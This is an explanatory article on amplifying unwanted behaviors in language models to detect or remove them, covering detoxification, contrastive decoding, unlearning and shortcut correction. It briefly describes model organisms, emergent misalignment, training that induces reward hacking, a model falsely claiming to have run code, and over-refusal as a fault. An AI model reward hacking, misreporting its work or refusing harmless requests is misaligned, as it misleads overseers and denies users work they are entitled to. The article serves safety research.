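# Amplifying a behavior in order to locate and remove it

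## What does it mean to amplify a behavior in order to remove it?

In research on AI models, amplifying a behavior means deliberately making it stronger or more frequent than it is in the model under study. Some researchers do this to remove the behavior. In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) wanted the language model GPT-2 to write fewer toxic passages, so they trained a copy of it on toxic online comments. They then worked out how the training had changed the copy and applied the reverse of that change to the original, which became less toxic.

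Other methods push a model's internal state toward the behavior, exaggerate the difference between two versions of a model, or strengthen a trait during training so that training puts less pressure on the model to learn it. All of them depend on the exaggerated version showing something true about the ordinary one, which is not guaranteed. For example, a model trained on toxic comments becomes more toxic, but it may also pick up the slang, brevity and common topics of a comment section, and reversing the training reverses those too. The question for every method is whether the amplified difference isolates what produces the behavior or shows something else.

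### The parts of a language model

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a score, called a logit, for each token that could come next. The software converts logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each one and dividing it by the sum of the exponentials over the whole vocabulary. Adding the same number to every logit therefore leaves the probabilities unchanged. Adding 1 to a single logit multiplies that token's odds relative to any other token by about 2.7.

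A model passes its input through a stack of layers to produce logits; Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, has 36 layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to the current one, and a feed-forward network, which transforms the information at each token separately. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) stresses that each of these components adds its output to a running list of numbers that passes from layer to layer. A token's list at a given layer is called its activation. Because the activation is already a sum of contributions, a researcher can easily add or subtract another, which is called steering.

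Activations change with every input, while the weights, the stored numbers that determine all these computations, change only during training. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen dataset. The base model is the model before that fine-tuning, even if it had already been trained as a chatbot.

Most of the recent experiments use a lightweight form of fine-tuning called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. It freezes each weight matrix and trains two thin matrices whose product, times a scaling factor, is added to the frozen one. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which holds 16.8 million numbers, an adapter of rank 32 holds about 262,000. The whole change is kept separate from the original weights, and the scaling factor controls its strength. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) point out in *How to train your model organism* that multiplying the scaling factor by q gives the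 same model as mixing base and fine-tuned weights in the proportion (1 − q) to q. They use values between 0 and 1 to weaken a fine-tune, but the same arithmetic works outside that range, where q = 2 doubles the change made by training and q = −1 reverses it.

### Models that misbehave on purpose

Testing a removal method requires a model with a known fault. Researchers create one, called a model organism, by deliberately giving a model a particular behavior, and then check whether the method can find or remove that behavior. In the talk *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, Evan Hubinger compared the practice to mouse studies, where scientists produce a disease in the laboratory to understand it. Many of the model organisms in this literature come from one of two kinds of training.

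The first relies on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow bad data makes a model behave badly elsewhere. Betley and colleagues discovered it when GPT-4o, trained only on insecure code, advocated the eradication of humanity in answers to unrelated questions. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) defines it more strictly. The bad behavior must appear on prompts outside the training domain, its content must also lie outside that domain, and it must reflect a change in behavior rather than a loss of capability. A model trained on bad medical advice that then gives more bad medical advice does not meet this definition.

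Researchers still dispute why this happens. A leading explanation is that the base model already contains internal directions for various unpleasant characters, learned from ordinary human text, and that bad data strengthens them. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found that misalignment training strengthened features related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation in four open models. If this explanation is right, the fine-tuning amplifies something that was already in the model.

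In synthetic document fine-tuning, a language model writes thousands of documents that treat a false statement as true, and researchers train the target model on them as if they were ordinary pre-training text. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) used documents that put the usual temperature for baking a cake at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. The fine-tuned model then used the wrong temperature in tasks that never asked about it directly, such as writing code for a smart oven. The documents can also describe how a model behaves. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (Hu, Wright and colleagues) used texts that discussed a supposed tendency of Claude to exploit flaws in the scoring of its tasks. The texts contained no demonstrations of the behavior, yet training on them could raise or lower its rate.

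### The shared formula

Many of the correction methods use the same piece of arithmetic:

**edited = original − λ(amplified − reference)**

Here λ (lambda) sets the strength of the correction. The reference is whatever the amplified version is compared with, so that what they have in common cancels out. It is often the original model.

The quantities can be logits, weights or activations. With logits, several models run side by side, and at every token the software subtracts a multiple of the difference between the misbehaving model's scores and the reference's scores. With weights, the subtraction happens once and leaves a single ordinary model. Ilharco and colleagues did this with GPT-2, choosing λ by testing on held-out data. With activations, "amplified" and "reference" are often the same model in two conditions, for instance giving rude answers and giving polite ones. The researcher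 takes the difference between the model's average activations in the two conditions and subtracts it at some layer while the model writes.

Subtracting one network's weights from another's is meaningless if the two were trained independently. Swapping two hidden units in a network, along with their connections, leaves its output unchanged, so independently trained networks can compute the same thing with weights that look unrelated. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, explain that a shared starting point avoids this problem because fine-tuning leaves the units in their old roles. They add that models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint tend to lie in one region of low error, which is why averaging their weights usually works. But that result applies to points between two models. Reversing a fine-tune moves the original model away from the fine-tuned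 copy, beyond the segment that joins them, where the result doesn't guarantee low error.

### What else gets subtracted

Call the measured difference b + c, where b belongs to the behavior and c is everything else the amplification changed. Then

**edited = original − λb − λc**

Subtracting λb removes some or all of the behavior, while subtracting λc does damage. Raising λ increases both terms in the same proportion, so no value of λ separates them.

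Suppose there are three possible next tokens, and the original model gives "thanks" and "lol" a logit of 2 each and "idiot" a logit of 1. Training on toxic comments raises the logit of "idiot" by 2, which is b. It also raises the logit of "lol" by 2, which is c, because people write "lol" in comment sections. In a matched reference, a copy of the original model trained on polite comments from the same site, the logit of "lol" rises by 1.8 and that of "idiot" stays the same. With λ = 1, the probabilities are as follows.

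| | "thanks" | "lol" | "idiot" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 42% | 42% | 16% |
| Edited, with the original as reference | 84% | 11% | 4% |
| Edited, with the matched reference | 54% | 44% | 3% |

Both edits suppress the insult, but only the one using the matched reference leaves the harmless slang roughly unchanged. The matched reference shares most of c, so the subtraction cancels the shared part.

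Domingues and colleagues apply this logic to measurement. For twelve of their thirteen harmful datasets, they train a control model on the same prompts with good answers, using the same settings and random seed. Misalignment in the controls stayed near zero, so training on the topic or format alone did not produce it. But a matched control cancels only the effects that the two training runs share. If the bad answers are also shorter or more confident than the good ones, the difference between the two models still reflects length and confidence.

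The strength of a behavior is a poor guide to the size of c, or how much else the training changed. Wang and colleagues, who use the term "collateral damage", compared two model organisms that each showed an implanted quirk about cake baking in about 71% of cases. One answered ordinary questions normally, while the other repeated itself. In a different set of organisms, trained to answer a car-buying question with a single "yes" or "no", conversational quality had dropped to 85.7% of the base model's score, and a measure of how natural the written reasoning looked had dropped to 46.7%. One example from that set gave no reasons when asked to explain its decision. Retraining with another method, which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, recovered much of the loss.

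Slocum and colleagues found that models trained on synthetic documents tended to bring up the implanted fact when answering unrelated questions. They reduced this by putting a marker at the start of each document and mixing in an equal number of ordinary web pages.

The split into b and c is a notational convenience, and no instrument measures the two separately. A network's output also does not change in strict proportion to changes in its weights or activations, so halving b may not halve the behavior. Researchers can instead test the edited model twice, once for the behavior and once on tasks where its performance should not have changed.

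### Detecting, locating and removing

Researchers amplify a behavior to detect it, locate it or remove it. Detecting a behavior means establishing that a model has it. Locating it means finding the weights, components or internal directions that produce it, and removing it means changing the model so that it no longer shows the behavior. Papers often conflate these aims, but there is strong evidence that achieving one does not guarantee achieving the others.

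*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao et al., 2026) uses amplification only to detect a behavior. The method fine-tunes a model on blatant examples of a suspected behavior, training only a small, random share of the adapter's parameters. Under this restriction, a model that already has the behavior in hidden form learns to show it openly, while a model without it mostly does not. For example, the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes falsely reports having run code. With 5% of the parameters trainable, its score for this behavior reached 64% of what it reached with all of them trainable. The figure was zero for lashing out in anger and for recommending hard drugs, neither of which an extensive search had managed to provoke. A high figure is good evidence that the model already has the behavior, but because the trainable parameters are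 chosen at random, it does not show where in the model the behavior comes from. The fine-tuning also leaves the model with more of the behavior than before.

Being able to detect a property perfectly doesn't guarantee being able to control it. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) found a direction in a model's activations that separated real from invented people and things named in prompts without error. The direction that made the model refuse to answer was about 83 degrees away, nearly at a right angle. Anything that reliably accompanies a property is enough to detect it, but control requires something that later computation uses. One direction can sometimes serve both purposes, as in the same experiments, where a single direction both identified the output's format and switched it.

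Adding a behavior and removing it can affect a model differently, which matters for methods that amplify a behavior to learn how to remove it. In *Detecting and Steering LLMs' Empathy in Action* (2025), steering the model Dolphin toward empathy succeeded in 94.4% of cases, but steering it away made its output break down.

Locating something also doesn't show where to change it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, traced 652 facts in the older model GPT-J. They scrambled the subject of a sentence, restored the activations at a few layers and measured how far the right answer recovered. Then they overwrote the facts by editing weights at various layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised that only to 94.8%, so tracing gave almost no help in deciding where to edit.

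In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) report a more encouraging result. In each of three misaligned versions of Qwen2.5-3B, they picked the five attention heads that contributed most to a "misalignment direction" and replaced those heads' outputs with the base model's. Misaligned answers fell from 50.7% to 12.5% in the version trained on risky financial advice and from 41.7% to 11.1% in the one trained on extreme sports, but only from 38.9% to 22.9% in the medical version. Replacing randomly chosen heads in the same layers had a smaller effect in all three versions. The heads do seem to matter, although the test used only nine prompts and more than half of the medical misalignment remained.

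Researchers can remove a behavior without locating it, because subtracting a whole fine-tune changes every weight that the training changed. Removal can also succeed just by breaking the model, since a model that produces gibberish will pass most tests for toxicity.

Three errors cause much of the difficulty in interpreting these results. The first is a confounded contrast, in which the amplified and reference versions differ in more than the behavior. Haseeb and Tahir, for example, note that their direction may also encode the content or style of the answers. The second is amplifying too strongly, which pushes the model so far from its normal state that its output reflects the damage rather than the behavior. The third is mistaking a sufficient cause for a necessary one, when amplifying the cause produces the behavior but the model usually produces it another way and would still do so without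 that cause.

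## Can a model trained to misbehave be subtracted from another model's predictions?

Researchers have mostly tried this subtraction on toxic language, where it worked well on GPT-2 and less evenly on later models. In *DExperts*, Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021) trained one copy of GPT-2 on toxic online comments and another on non-toxic ones, and ran both alongside the original. At each step, they lowered the original's score for any token that the toxic copy scored higher than the non-toxic copy did. This made toxic output much rarer without changing the original model's weights.

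### How the subtraction works

The model trained on the unwanted behavior is the anti-expert, and the one trained on its opposite is the expert. Both read the same text as the base model. If z stands for the base model's logits, z⁺ for the expert's and z⁻ for the anti-expert's, the software draws the next token from

**softmax(z + α(z⁺ − z⁻))**

Softmax converts logits into probabilities, and α sets the strength of the correction. The software then adds the chosen token to the text, and all three models compute new logits for the longer text.

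In terms of probabilities, the formula divides the expert's probability for each token by the anti-expert's, raises that ratio to the power α, and multiplies the base model's probability by the result. It then rescales the products to sum to one. If the anti-expert gives a token twice the probability that the expert does, the token's value before rescaling is half its base probability at α = 1 and a quarter at α = 2.

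Often a researcher has examples of a bad behavior but no matching examples of good behavior. The base model can then stand in for the expert. Replacing z⁺ with z gives

**softmax((1 + α)z − αz⁻)**

With a negative α, the same arithmetic strengthens the behavior, which is useful for detecting it.

The choice of expert matters a lot, as an example with three possible tokens and α = 1 shows. The expert and the anti-expert were both trained on online comments, so both give "lol" a high score, but only the anti-expert gives the insult a high score.

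| | Neutral word | Insult | "lol" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base logits | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Expert logits | 2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Anti-expert logits | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Probability, base model | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| Probability, with expert and anti-expert | 92.6% | 2.8% | 4.6% |
| Probability, with anti-expert only | 94.6% | 4.7% | 0.6% |

Using both models lowers the insult's probability from 24.5% to 2.8%. The expert is the matched reference, so the two models' scores for "lol" cancel, and the word loses probability only because the neutral word gains some. Without the expert, the logit of "lol" drops to −2 and its probability to 0.6%.

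### Toxicity in GPT-2

Liu and colleagues used a public collection of online comments that human annotators had labeled for toxicity. They trained the anti-expert on about 160,000 comments that at least half of the annotators had marked as toxic, and the expert on about 1.4 million that no annotator had marked as toxic. The base model was GPT-2 Large, with 774 million parameters. They gave it 10,000 harmless opening phrases from web text, generated 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each, and scored them with Perspective API, an automatic toxicity classifier. They set α to 2 based on the tradeoff between toxicity and fluency.

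The toxicity figures below are the probability that at least one of a prompt's 25 continuations was toxic. Perplexity measures how poorly another language model, here the larger GPT-2 XL, predicts the text, and lower values usually mean more fluent text.

| | Probability of toxic output | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.520 | 25 |
| Non-toxic expert writing alone | 0.464 | 41 |
| Base model with anti-expert only | 0.191 | 52 |
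| Base model with both, small versions | 0.118 | 38 |
| Base model with both, large versions | 0.128 | 32 |

The non-toxic expert by itself was hardly less toxic than ordinary GPT-2, so most of the improvement came from the anti-expert rather than from training on clean comments. But using the anti-expert alone doubled the perplexity and made the continuations more alike. Adding the expert undid much of that damage and reduced toxicity further. Liu and colleagues attribute the damage to a poor contrast between the base model and the anti-expert, which, as in the "lol" example, differ in subject and style as well as toxicity.

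The extra models can be small. Versions with 124 million parameters reduced toxicity slightly more than the large ones, but made the text somewhat less fluent. The extra models also don't have to share an origin with the model they correct. Large GPT-2 experts and anti-experts cut GPT-3 Ada's probability of toxic output from 0.515 to 0.111. The researchers could reach Ada only through OpenAI's interface, so they could not have subtracted weights. Subtracting logits only requires that the models divide text into the same tokens, so that the scores line up.

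The method needed little data. Liu and colleagues retrained the expert and anti-expert on 40,960 tokens each. For the anti-expert, this was about 650 toxic comments and took three minutes of training on one graphics processor. Toxicity still fell to about the level of the best competing method. More data improved the results, but a few hundred examples were apparently enough for the anti-expert to learn the main features of toxic language.

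A second experiment, on sentiment, shows how much the effectiveness of using only an anti-expert depends on the task. For openings that GPT-2 always continued negatively, an expert trained on positive film reviews and an anti-expert trained on negative ones together made 36% of continuations positive. The anti-expert alone made 4% positive, although at a lower α. A model pushed away from toxicity still has plenty of acceptable things to write, but one pushed away from negative sentiment can produce neutral text instead of positive text.

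### How far the result carries

The toxicity figures make the change look larger than it would to someone reading single continuations. Human raters who compared one continuation from each system judged the DExperts version less toxic only 10% more often than the reverse. One reason is that most single continuations are harmless even without DExperts. In *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026) repeated the experiment on GPT-2 Small with one continuation per prompt. Only 4.2% of the uncorrected model's output was toxic, and DExperts reduced that to zero.

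They also tried prompts designed to draw out implicit hate speech, which expresses a stereotype in polite language. On these prompts, 1.5% of the corrected model's output was still toxic. They suggest that the anti-expert had learned from openly abusive comments and so was little help against subtler ones. That is plausible, but they give no figure for the uncorrected model on the same prompts. The classifier is also poor at recognizing implicit hate, so the true rate may be higher.

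On larger models the effect has varied. *Detoxification for LLM* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared its own method with DExperts, using a different classifier and prompts about social groups. With DExperts, the probability of toxic output from Falcon-7B fell from 0.59 to 0.29, while its perplexity rose from 11 to 28. The probability fell from 0.59 to 0.45 for LLaMA2-7B and from 0.54 to 0.48 for GPT2-XL. These numbers are not directly comparable with the 2021 ones, but they suggest that the original result was close to a best case.

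### Subtracting a weaker model

The subtracted model can also simply be a weaker one. In *Contrastive Decoding*, Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) observed that small language models repeat themselves and drift off topic more than large ones from the same family. They therefore used a small model, the "amateur", as the anti-expert, with no additional training. They score each token by subtracting its log-probability under the small model from its log-probability under the large one. In one example, the large model's most probable continuations repeated place names already in the text. After the subtraction, the correct year, 1961, scored above these, although the large model had given it a probability of only 0.1.

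On its own, this score produces gibberish. A difference of logarithms is the logarithm of a ratio, and the ratio of two tiny probabilities can be enormous. In the same example, the nonsensical token "NetMessage" had a probability of 3 in a billion under the large model and 8 in 100 trillion under the small one. The first number is almost 40,000 times the second, so the token outscored every sensible continuation. The score also undervalues correct tokens that both models predict confidently. After the fragment "unic", both gave the rest of "unicorn" a probability of about 0.99, so its score was near zero.

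Li and colleagues fixed both problems with a plausibility constraint. Before subtracting, they discard every token whose probability under the large model is less than a tenth of the most likely token's. This removes "NetMessage". After "unic", it leaves only the correct ending, which is then chosen despite its low score. Without the constraint, a measure of how closely the output resembled human text fell from 0.92 to 0.01.

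DExperts needs a similar safeguard, even though its formula keeps the base model's logits. Suppose an expert and an anti-expert disagreed about "NetMessage" as sharply as those two models did. At α = 2, the correction would multiply the token's probability by about 1.4 billion before rescaling, enough to raise it from 3 in a billion to above that of any ordinary word. Liu and colleagues avoid this by choosing only among the tokens that make up the top 90% of the base model's probability.

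*Explaining and Improving Contrastive Decoding* (Chang, Peng and colleagues, 2024) explains mathematically why subtracting a small model's logits from a large model's can help. If a token's logit changes linearly with the logarithm of model size, two models are enough to determine the line. Subtracting a fraction of the small model's logit from the large model's then gives, up to a constant factor, the logit of a much larger model on the same line. For models with 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, subtracting half of the small model's logits imitates a model with about 680 billion.

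The account also predicts when the method fails. Suppose a question has the obvious answer "bees". The small and the large model both get it right, but the large one also gives some probability to "invertebrates". Subtraction extrapolates this increase and ranks "invertebrates" first. Chang and colleagues call this "obvious blindness", and the plausibility constraint only reduces it, because both answers can be plausible enough to pass. They add that the two models should have the same training data. If the small model's data mentioned one politician more often than the large model's did, subtraction would favor the rival because of the difference in data, not size. Using an anti-expert without a matched expert has the same weakness.

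### Whether the subtraction does the work

A method that combines a subtraction with a filter can get its benefit from either one. The clearest example is in models that describe images, which often hallucinate objects that aren't there. A popular fix runs the model a second time on a degraded input, such as a noisy picture, and subtracts the resulting predictions from the original ones. This is the anti-expert-only formula with the degraded run in place of the anti-expert, plus a plausibility constraint as the filter. In *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, Yin, Si and Wang (2025) argued that the reported improvements on a standard benchmark had nothing to do with hallucination.

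*Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (Bendre, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested the method's components separately. With ordinary sampling, LLaVA-v1.5-7B scored 57.4 on a measure of hallucinated objects in captions, where lower is better. Subtracting the noisy-image run gave 57.2. The plausibility constraint without any subtraction gave 53.4, and always choosing the most likely token gave 50.0. Keeping the constraint but replacing the subtracted difference with random numbers of similar size gave 51.4, better than with the real difference.

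The difference between the model's predictions on the original and noisy images contained almost no information about hallucination. On yes-or-no questions about whether an object was present, it pushed 96.5% of the model's wrong "yes" answers further toward "yes". The predictions on the noisy image still contained much of the information about what was in the picture, so the subtraction canceled information the method needed.

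This criticism is hard to apply to DExperts. Liu and colleagues sampled from the same top 90% of probability with and without the correction, so the filter can't explain the drop in toxicity. Their anti-expert had also learned the behavior they wanted to remove, whereas a noisy image only makes a model's task harder. But they didn't compare the correction with random noise of the same size, which would have been an easy and informative test.

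Even when subtraction improves the text, it may take more computation than necessary. In *An Empirical Study On Contrastive Search And Contrastive Decoding*, Su and Xu (2022) compared contrastive decoding with contrastive search, which uses a single model and penalizes tokens too similar to earlier ones. Human raters preferred contrastive search in about two-thirds of comparisons.

### What researchers do now

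Researchers now use DExperts and contrastive decoding mostly as baselines for newer methods, partly because of the compute they need to run. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026) points out that DExperts needs separately trained models and a pass through each one for every token. Liu and colleagues measured 0.09 seconds per continuation for GPT-2 Large alone and 0.33 seconds with two large helper models. In the replication by Surana and colleagues, the time rose from 0.2 to 2 seconds.

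The other limit is that the underlying model never changes, so anyone who runs it without the helpers gets the original behavior back.

Some recent work avoids both limits by using the subtraction only once, to produce training data. *UniDetox* (2025) subtracts a toxic model's predictions from those of its base model, generates text from the result, and fine-tunes other models on that text. Text generated this way is often incoherent, which can harm the models trained on it. Shao and colleagues instead have a model rewrite toxic passages politely. As it writes, they lower the scores of only those tokens that a small toxic model favors more than the rewriting model does, and they lower them further when the two models disagree more. Training GPT2-XL on the rewritten passages reduced its probability of producing toxic output from 0.54 to 0.18, and it did not need a second model running beside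 it afterwards.

In an ablation, polite rewriting instructions alone lowered the probability only to 0.48, and adding the toxic model lowered it to 0.26. The remaining improvement came with the full procedure, which also chooses among several rewrites. But the toxic model made almost no difference when the rewriting model had 7 billion parameters instead of 3 billion. The trained models also wrote less varied text.

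A method called HeadEdit needs no second model at all. A language model's last step multiplies its final activation by a large matrix, the unembedding matrix, to get the logits. He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *HeadEdit*, correct the activation just before this step. They start with pairs of completions to the same prompt, one good and one bad, and record the final activations as the model processes each. They take the difference within each pair, subtract the average difference, and find the few directions along which the remaining differences vary most. If the columns of V are these directions and h is the current activation, the corrected activation is

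**h − αVVᵀh**

The product VVᵀh is the part of the activation that lies along the chosen directions. Setting α to 1 removes this part, a smaller value weakens it, and a larger one reverses it. Because the next step is a single matrix multiplication, changing the activation this way is equivalent to subtracting a correction from every logit, as DExperts does. The correction varies with the prompt because it depends on the current activation. Computing it adds almost nothing to the running time.

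He and colleagues tested three faults in three small models: refusing harmless requests, calling tools unnecessarily, and giving in when a user disputes a correct answer. Accuracy improved in all nine combinations of model and fault. For Qwen3-4B, it rose from 60.6% to 71.6% on refusals, from 57.0% to 66.1% on tool use, and from 37.8% to 47.1% on disputed facts. The researchers also ran the control that the image methods failed, applying corrections of the same size along random directions. These had almost no effect, so the improvement depended on the direction of the corrections.

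Like DExperts, HeadEdit leaves the weights unchanged, so it has the same limit. It can also suppress behavior worth keeping. The researchers applied it to a copy of Qwen3-4B they had already fine-tuned on the same pairs. Unnecessary tool calls fell from 92.8% to 43.1%, but the share of necessary calls the model made also fell, from 99.6% to 73.8%.

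## Can overtraining show which tokens and training examples carry a fault?

Researchers can also use a model overtrained on unwanted material to find the tokens or examples affected by that material. These are probably the ones where its predictions differ most from an ordinary model's, and researchers can then retrain on just those. This has worked well for faults that a model learns quickly, such as a hidden trigger in a tenth of its training images, but badly for rare or slowly learned faults and for material the model already knew so well that more training changed little.

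### Finding the tokens that belong to a book

Eldan and Russinovich (2023), in *Who's Harry Potter?*, tried to make the chat version of Llama-2-7B forget the Harry Potter novels without retraining it from scratch. Training on the books in reverse would lower the probability of every word the model predicts correctly, even though most words in a novel have little to do with its plot. If a character says "My name is Harry", reverse training mostly damages the model's understanding of "my name is". If it does make "Ron" less likely as the name of Harry's best friend, the model just answers "Hermione" instead.

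The researchers needed to know which word a model that had never seen the books would have chosen. To estimate this, they first trained a copy of the model further on the books and on synthetic discussions of them, about 3.1 million tokens in all. This reinforced model brings up the books without any prompting. It completes "His best friends were" with Ron and Hermione even if nothing in the text mentions Harry. Eldan and Russinovich treat any token whose logit rises in the reinforced model as specific to the books, and lower its score:

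**v_generic = v_base − α·ReLU(v_reinforced − v_base)**

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so only increases count. Without ReLU, this would be the formula for subtracting an anti-expert from its own base model. The researchers set α to 5.

For example, both models tend to continue "Harry Potter went back to class where he saw" with "Ron" or "Hermione". The logits below are invented to show how the formula works.

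| | "Ron" | "Hermione" | "a" | "of" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 8.0 | 7.5 | 6.0 | 1.0 |
| Reinforced model | 8.6 | 7.9 | 5.7 | −0.5 |
| Generic score, with ReLU | 5.0 | 5.5 | 6.0 | 1.0 |
| Generic score, without ReLU | 5.0 | 5.5 | 7.5 | 8.5 |

Without ReLU, the top token is the ungrammatical "of" rather than the harmless "a", because the formula also raises the score of any token that the extra training made less likely. Eldan and Russinovich found that the ReLU version worked better. Their intuition was that only the logits that rose contained the information they wanted.

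The formula fails in two situations. If the base model ranks "Ron" first and the reinforced model ranks "Hermione" first, the logit of "Ron" may not rise, and "Ron" remains the top prediction. The formula can also fail when the base model's probabilities are already close to 100%. After "Harry Potter's two best friends are", the base model gives almost 100% probability to "Ron" or "Hermione". Training changes a prediction less as its probability approaches 100%, so reinforcement barely moves these logits, and the formula can miss the tokens most typical of the books.

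Eldan and Russinovich therefore added a translation step. They had GPT-4 compile a dictionary of about 1,500 expressions from the books with generic replacements, such as "Jon" for "Harry" and "Mystic Academy" for "Hogwarts". The base model is given the example sentence with "Jon" in it, while the reinforced model is given the original. The base model assigns "Ron" a low probability in a sentence about Jon, so the gap between the two models is now large. The formula lowers the score of "Ron" accordingly, and the token with the highest remaining score becomes the label. Eldan and Russinovich then fine-tune the base model on the original sentence with this label, so that "Harry" no longer leads to "Ron".

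The fine-tuning took about one GPU-hour. To measure familiarity, the researchers had GPT-4 grade how much the model's completions of 300 prompts contained details and themes from the books. The familiarity score fell from 0.290 to 0.007, while none of the model's scores on seven general benchmarks dropped by more than 2.6 percentage points. The fine-tuned model described Harry Potter's two best friends as "a talking cat and a dragon".

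Most of this success came from the dictionary. Reinforcement alone never reduced familiarity by more than about 30%, and it had no effect on basic prompts such as the one about Harry's best friends. The dictionary alone could match the full method's familiarity score, but it reduced general ability more. Accuracy on WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning, fell to 61%, compared with about 66% for the full method. Overtraining made the edit more precise, but it couldn't identify the tokens by itself.

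### What the model still knew

Eldan and Russinovich released their model and invited others to look for remaining knowledge of Harry Potter. Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, found quite a lot. The model scored 77% below the original on the familiarity measure, and it also scored lower when the prompts were translated into Spanish and Russian. But it answered short trivia questions about the books slightly better than the original. Simple classifiers trained on its activations predicted the answers to easy questions as accurately as those trained on the original's. Fine-tuning on 8,000 sentences, about a tenth of the books, brought familiarity close to the original level.

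The familiarity test gives a model a higher score for writing words specific to Harry Potter, and the method trains the model to avoid those words, so the test made the forgetting look more complete than it was. Lynch and colleagues also found damage in related subjects, including English mythology and the production of the films. The method changed how the model continued passages from the books but left most of its knowledge of them intact.

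More recent unlearning methods have a similar problem. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes a test by Lucki and colleagues on models that were supposed to have lost hazardous biology knowledge. They restored accuracy to 64.7%, compared with 64.4% before the unlearning, by removing certain directions from the activations without changing any weights. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) warns that multiple-choice questions can also miss the opposite problem, where a model has forgotten too much, and recommends adding questions that the model must answer in its own words.

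### Training one model to remember what another should forget

*Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates a further weakness of reverse training with a model that was supposed to forget Isaac Newton. The usual method raises the model's loss on the documents it should forget while keeping its predictions steady on a small set of documents it should retain. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct token, so it has no upper limit, and training can keep raising it until the model breaks. The retained documents are also far too few to cover everything else the model has learned. After five passes through the data, the model could no longer correctly answer when Geoffrey Hinton was born, a fact in neither set. After ten, it answered questions about Newton, Aristotle and Hinton by repeating the word "Christmas".

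Ji and colleagues train a separate, small assistant to do the opposite. It learns to predict the documents about Newton, and to give every token the same probability on the documents to be retained. They then subtract its logits from the original model's:

**l_new = l_original − α·l_assistant**

After "Isaac Newton was a famous", both models give "physicist" a high score, so the subtraction lowers that score. After "Aristotle was a famous", the assistant gives every token the same logit, so the subtraction leaves the probabilities unchanged.

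Both of the assistant's training goals have a limit, because its loss on the Newton documents can't fall below zero and its other predictions can't be flatter than uniform. The small size of the retained document set also matters less. A gap in that set could cause the original model to lose knowledge, but the assistant is supposed to have no knowledge of other subjects anyway. Ji and colleagues build the assistant from the first 8 of the original model's 32 layers, freeze these, and train an adapter of under 20 million parameters.

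The test used a Llama-2 model trained on facts about 200 fictional authors, 20 of whom it had to forget. "Forget quality" measures how closely the result resembles a model that never learned about those 20, with 1 as the best score. The new method scored 0.48, against 0.29 for the best alternative. The model's score on general usefulness stayed at 0.62 with the new method but fell to 0.53 with the alternative. The new method still did some damage, reducing the model's overlap with the correct answers about the other fictional authors from 98% to 86%.

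A comparison in the same experiment suggests that the improvement came from the reversal. A method that other researchers developed at about the same time also subtracts an assistant's logits, but trains the assistant with the usual goals. Its forget quality was at most 0.00004. The new method also needed paraphrases of the documents to be forgotten. Without them, its forget quality was almost zero, probably because the assistant had memorized particular sentences instead of the facts in them. As with any correction made only to the logits, the original model's weights still contain the knowledge.

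### Finding the examples that break a shortcut

Overtraining can also sort training data. Older work on image classifiers developed this idea, and its methods are now mainly baselines. In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) wanted to stop classifiers from relying on shortcuts, features that usually accompany the right answer but aren't the reason for it. In one of their datasets, 99% of the images of each handwritten digit had the same color. A classifier trained on it learned to recognize colors and was only 50% accurate on a test set where color and digit were unrelated.

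The most useful training images are the few that break the pattern, but nobody has labeled them. Nam and colleagues find them by training one classifier to rely on the shortcut as much as possible. They replace the usual loss with

**(1 − p^q) / q**

where p is the probability that the classifier gives the correct label, and q is between 0 and 1. This multiplies each example's usual influence on training by p^q. At q = 1, an image that the classifier already gets right with 90% probability keeps nine-tenths of its influence, while one at 10% keeps only a tenth. The classifier therefore concentrates on whatever it found easy at the start, which is color.

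They train a second classifier at the same time and weight each image by

**W = L_B / (L_B + L_D)**

where L_B is the biased classifier's loss on the image and L_D is the second classifier's. Suppose that most sevens are green. On a green seven, the losses might be 0.05 and 0.45, which gives a weight of 0.1. On a red seven they might be 4 and 1, which gives a weight of 0.8. The second classifier thus learns mostly from images in which color gives the wrong answer.

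To check whether the amplification was necessary, Nam and colleagues also tried replacing the deliberately biased classifier with an ordinary one. The table shows accuracy on balanced test sets when 99% of the training images fit the shortcut. In the second dataset, the shortcut is the type of image corruption that usually accompanies each kind of object.

| | Colored digits | Corrupted photographs |
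|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 50.3% | 22.7% |
| Weights from an ordinary classifier | 49.9% | 25.2% |
| Weights from an amplified classifier | 74.0% | 41.4% |

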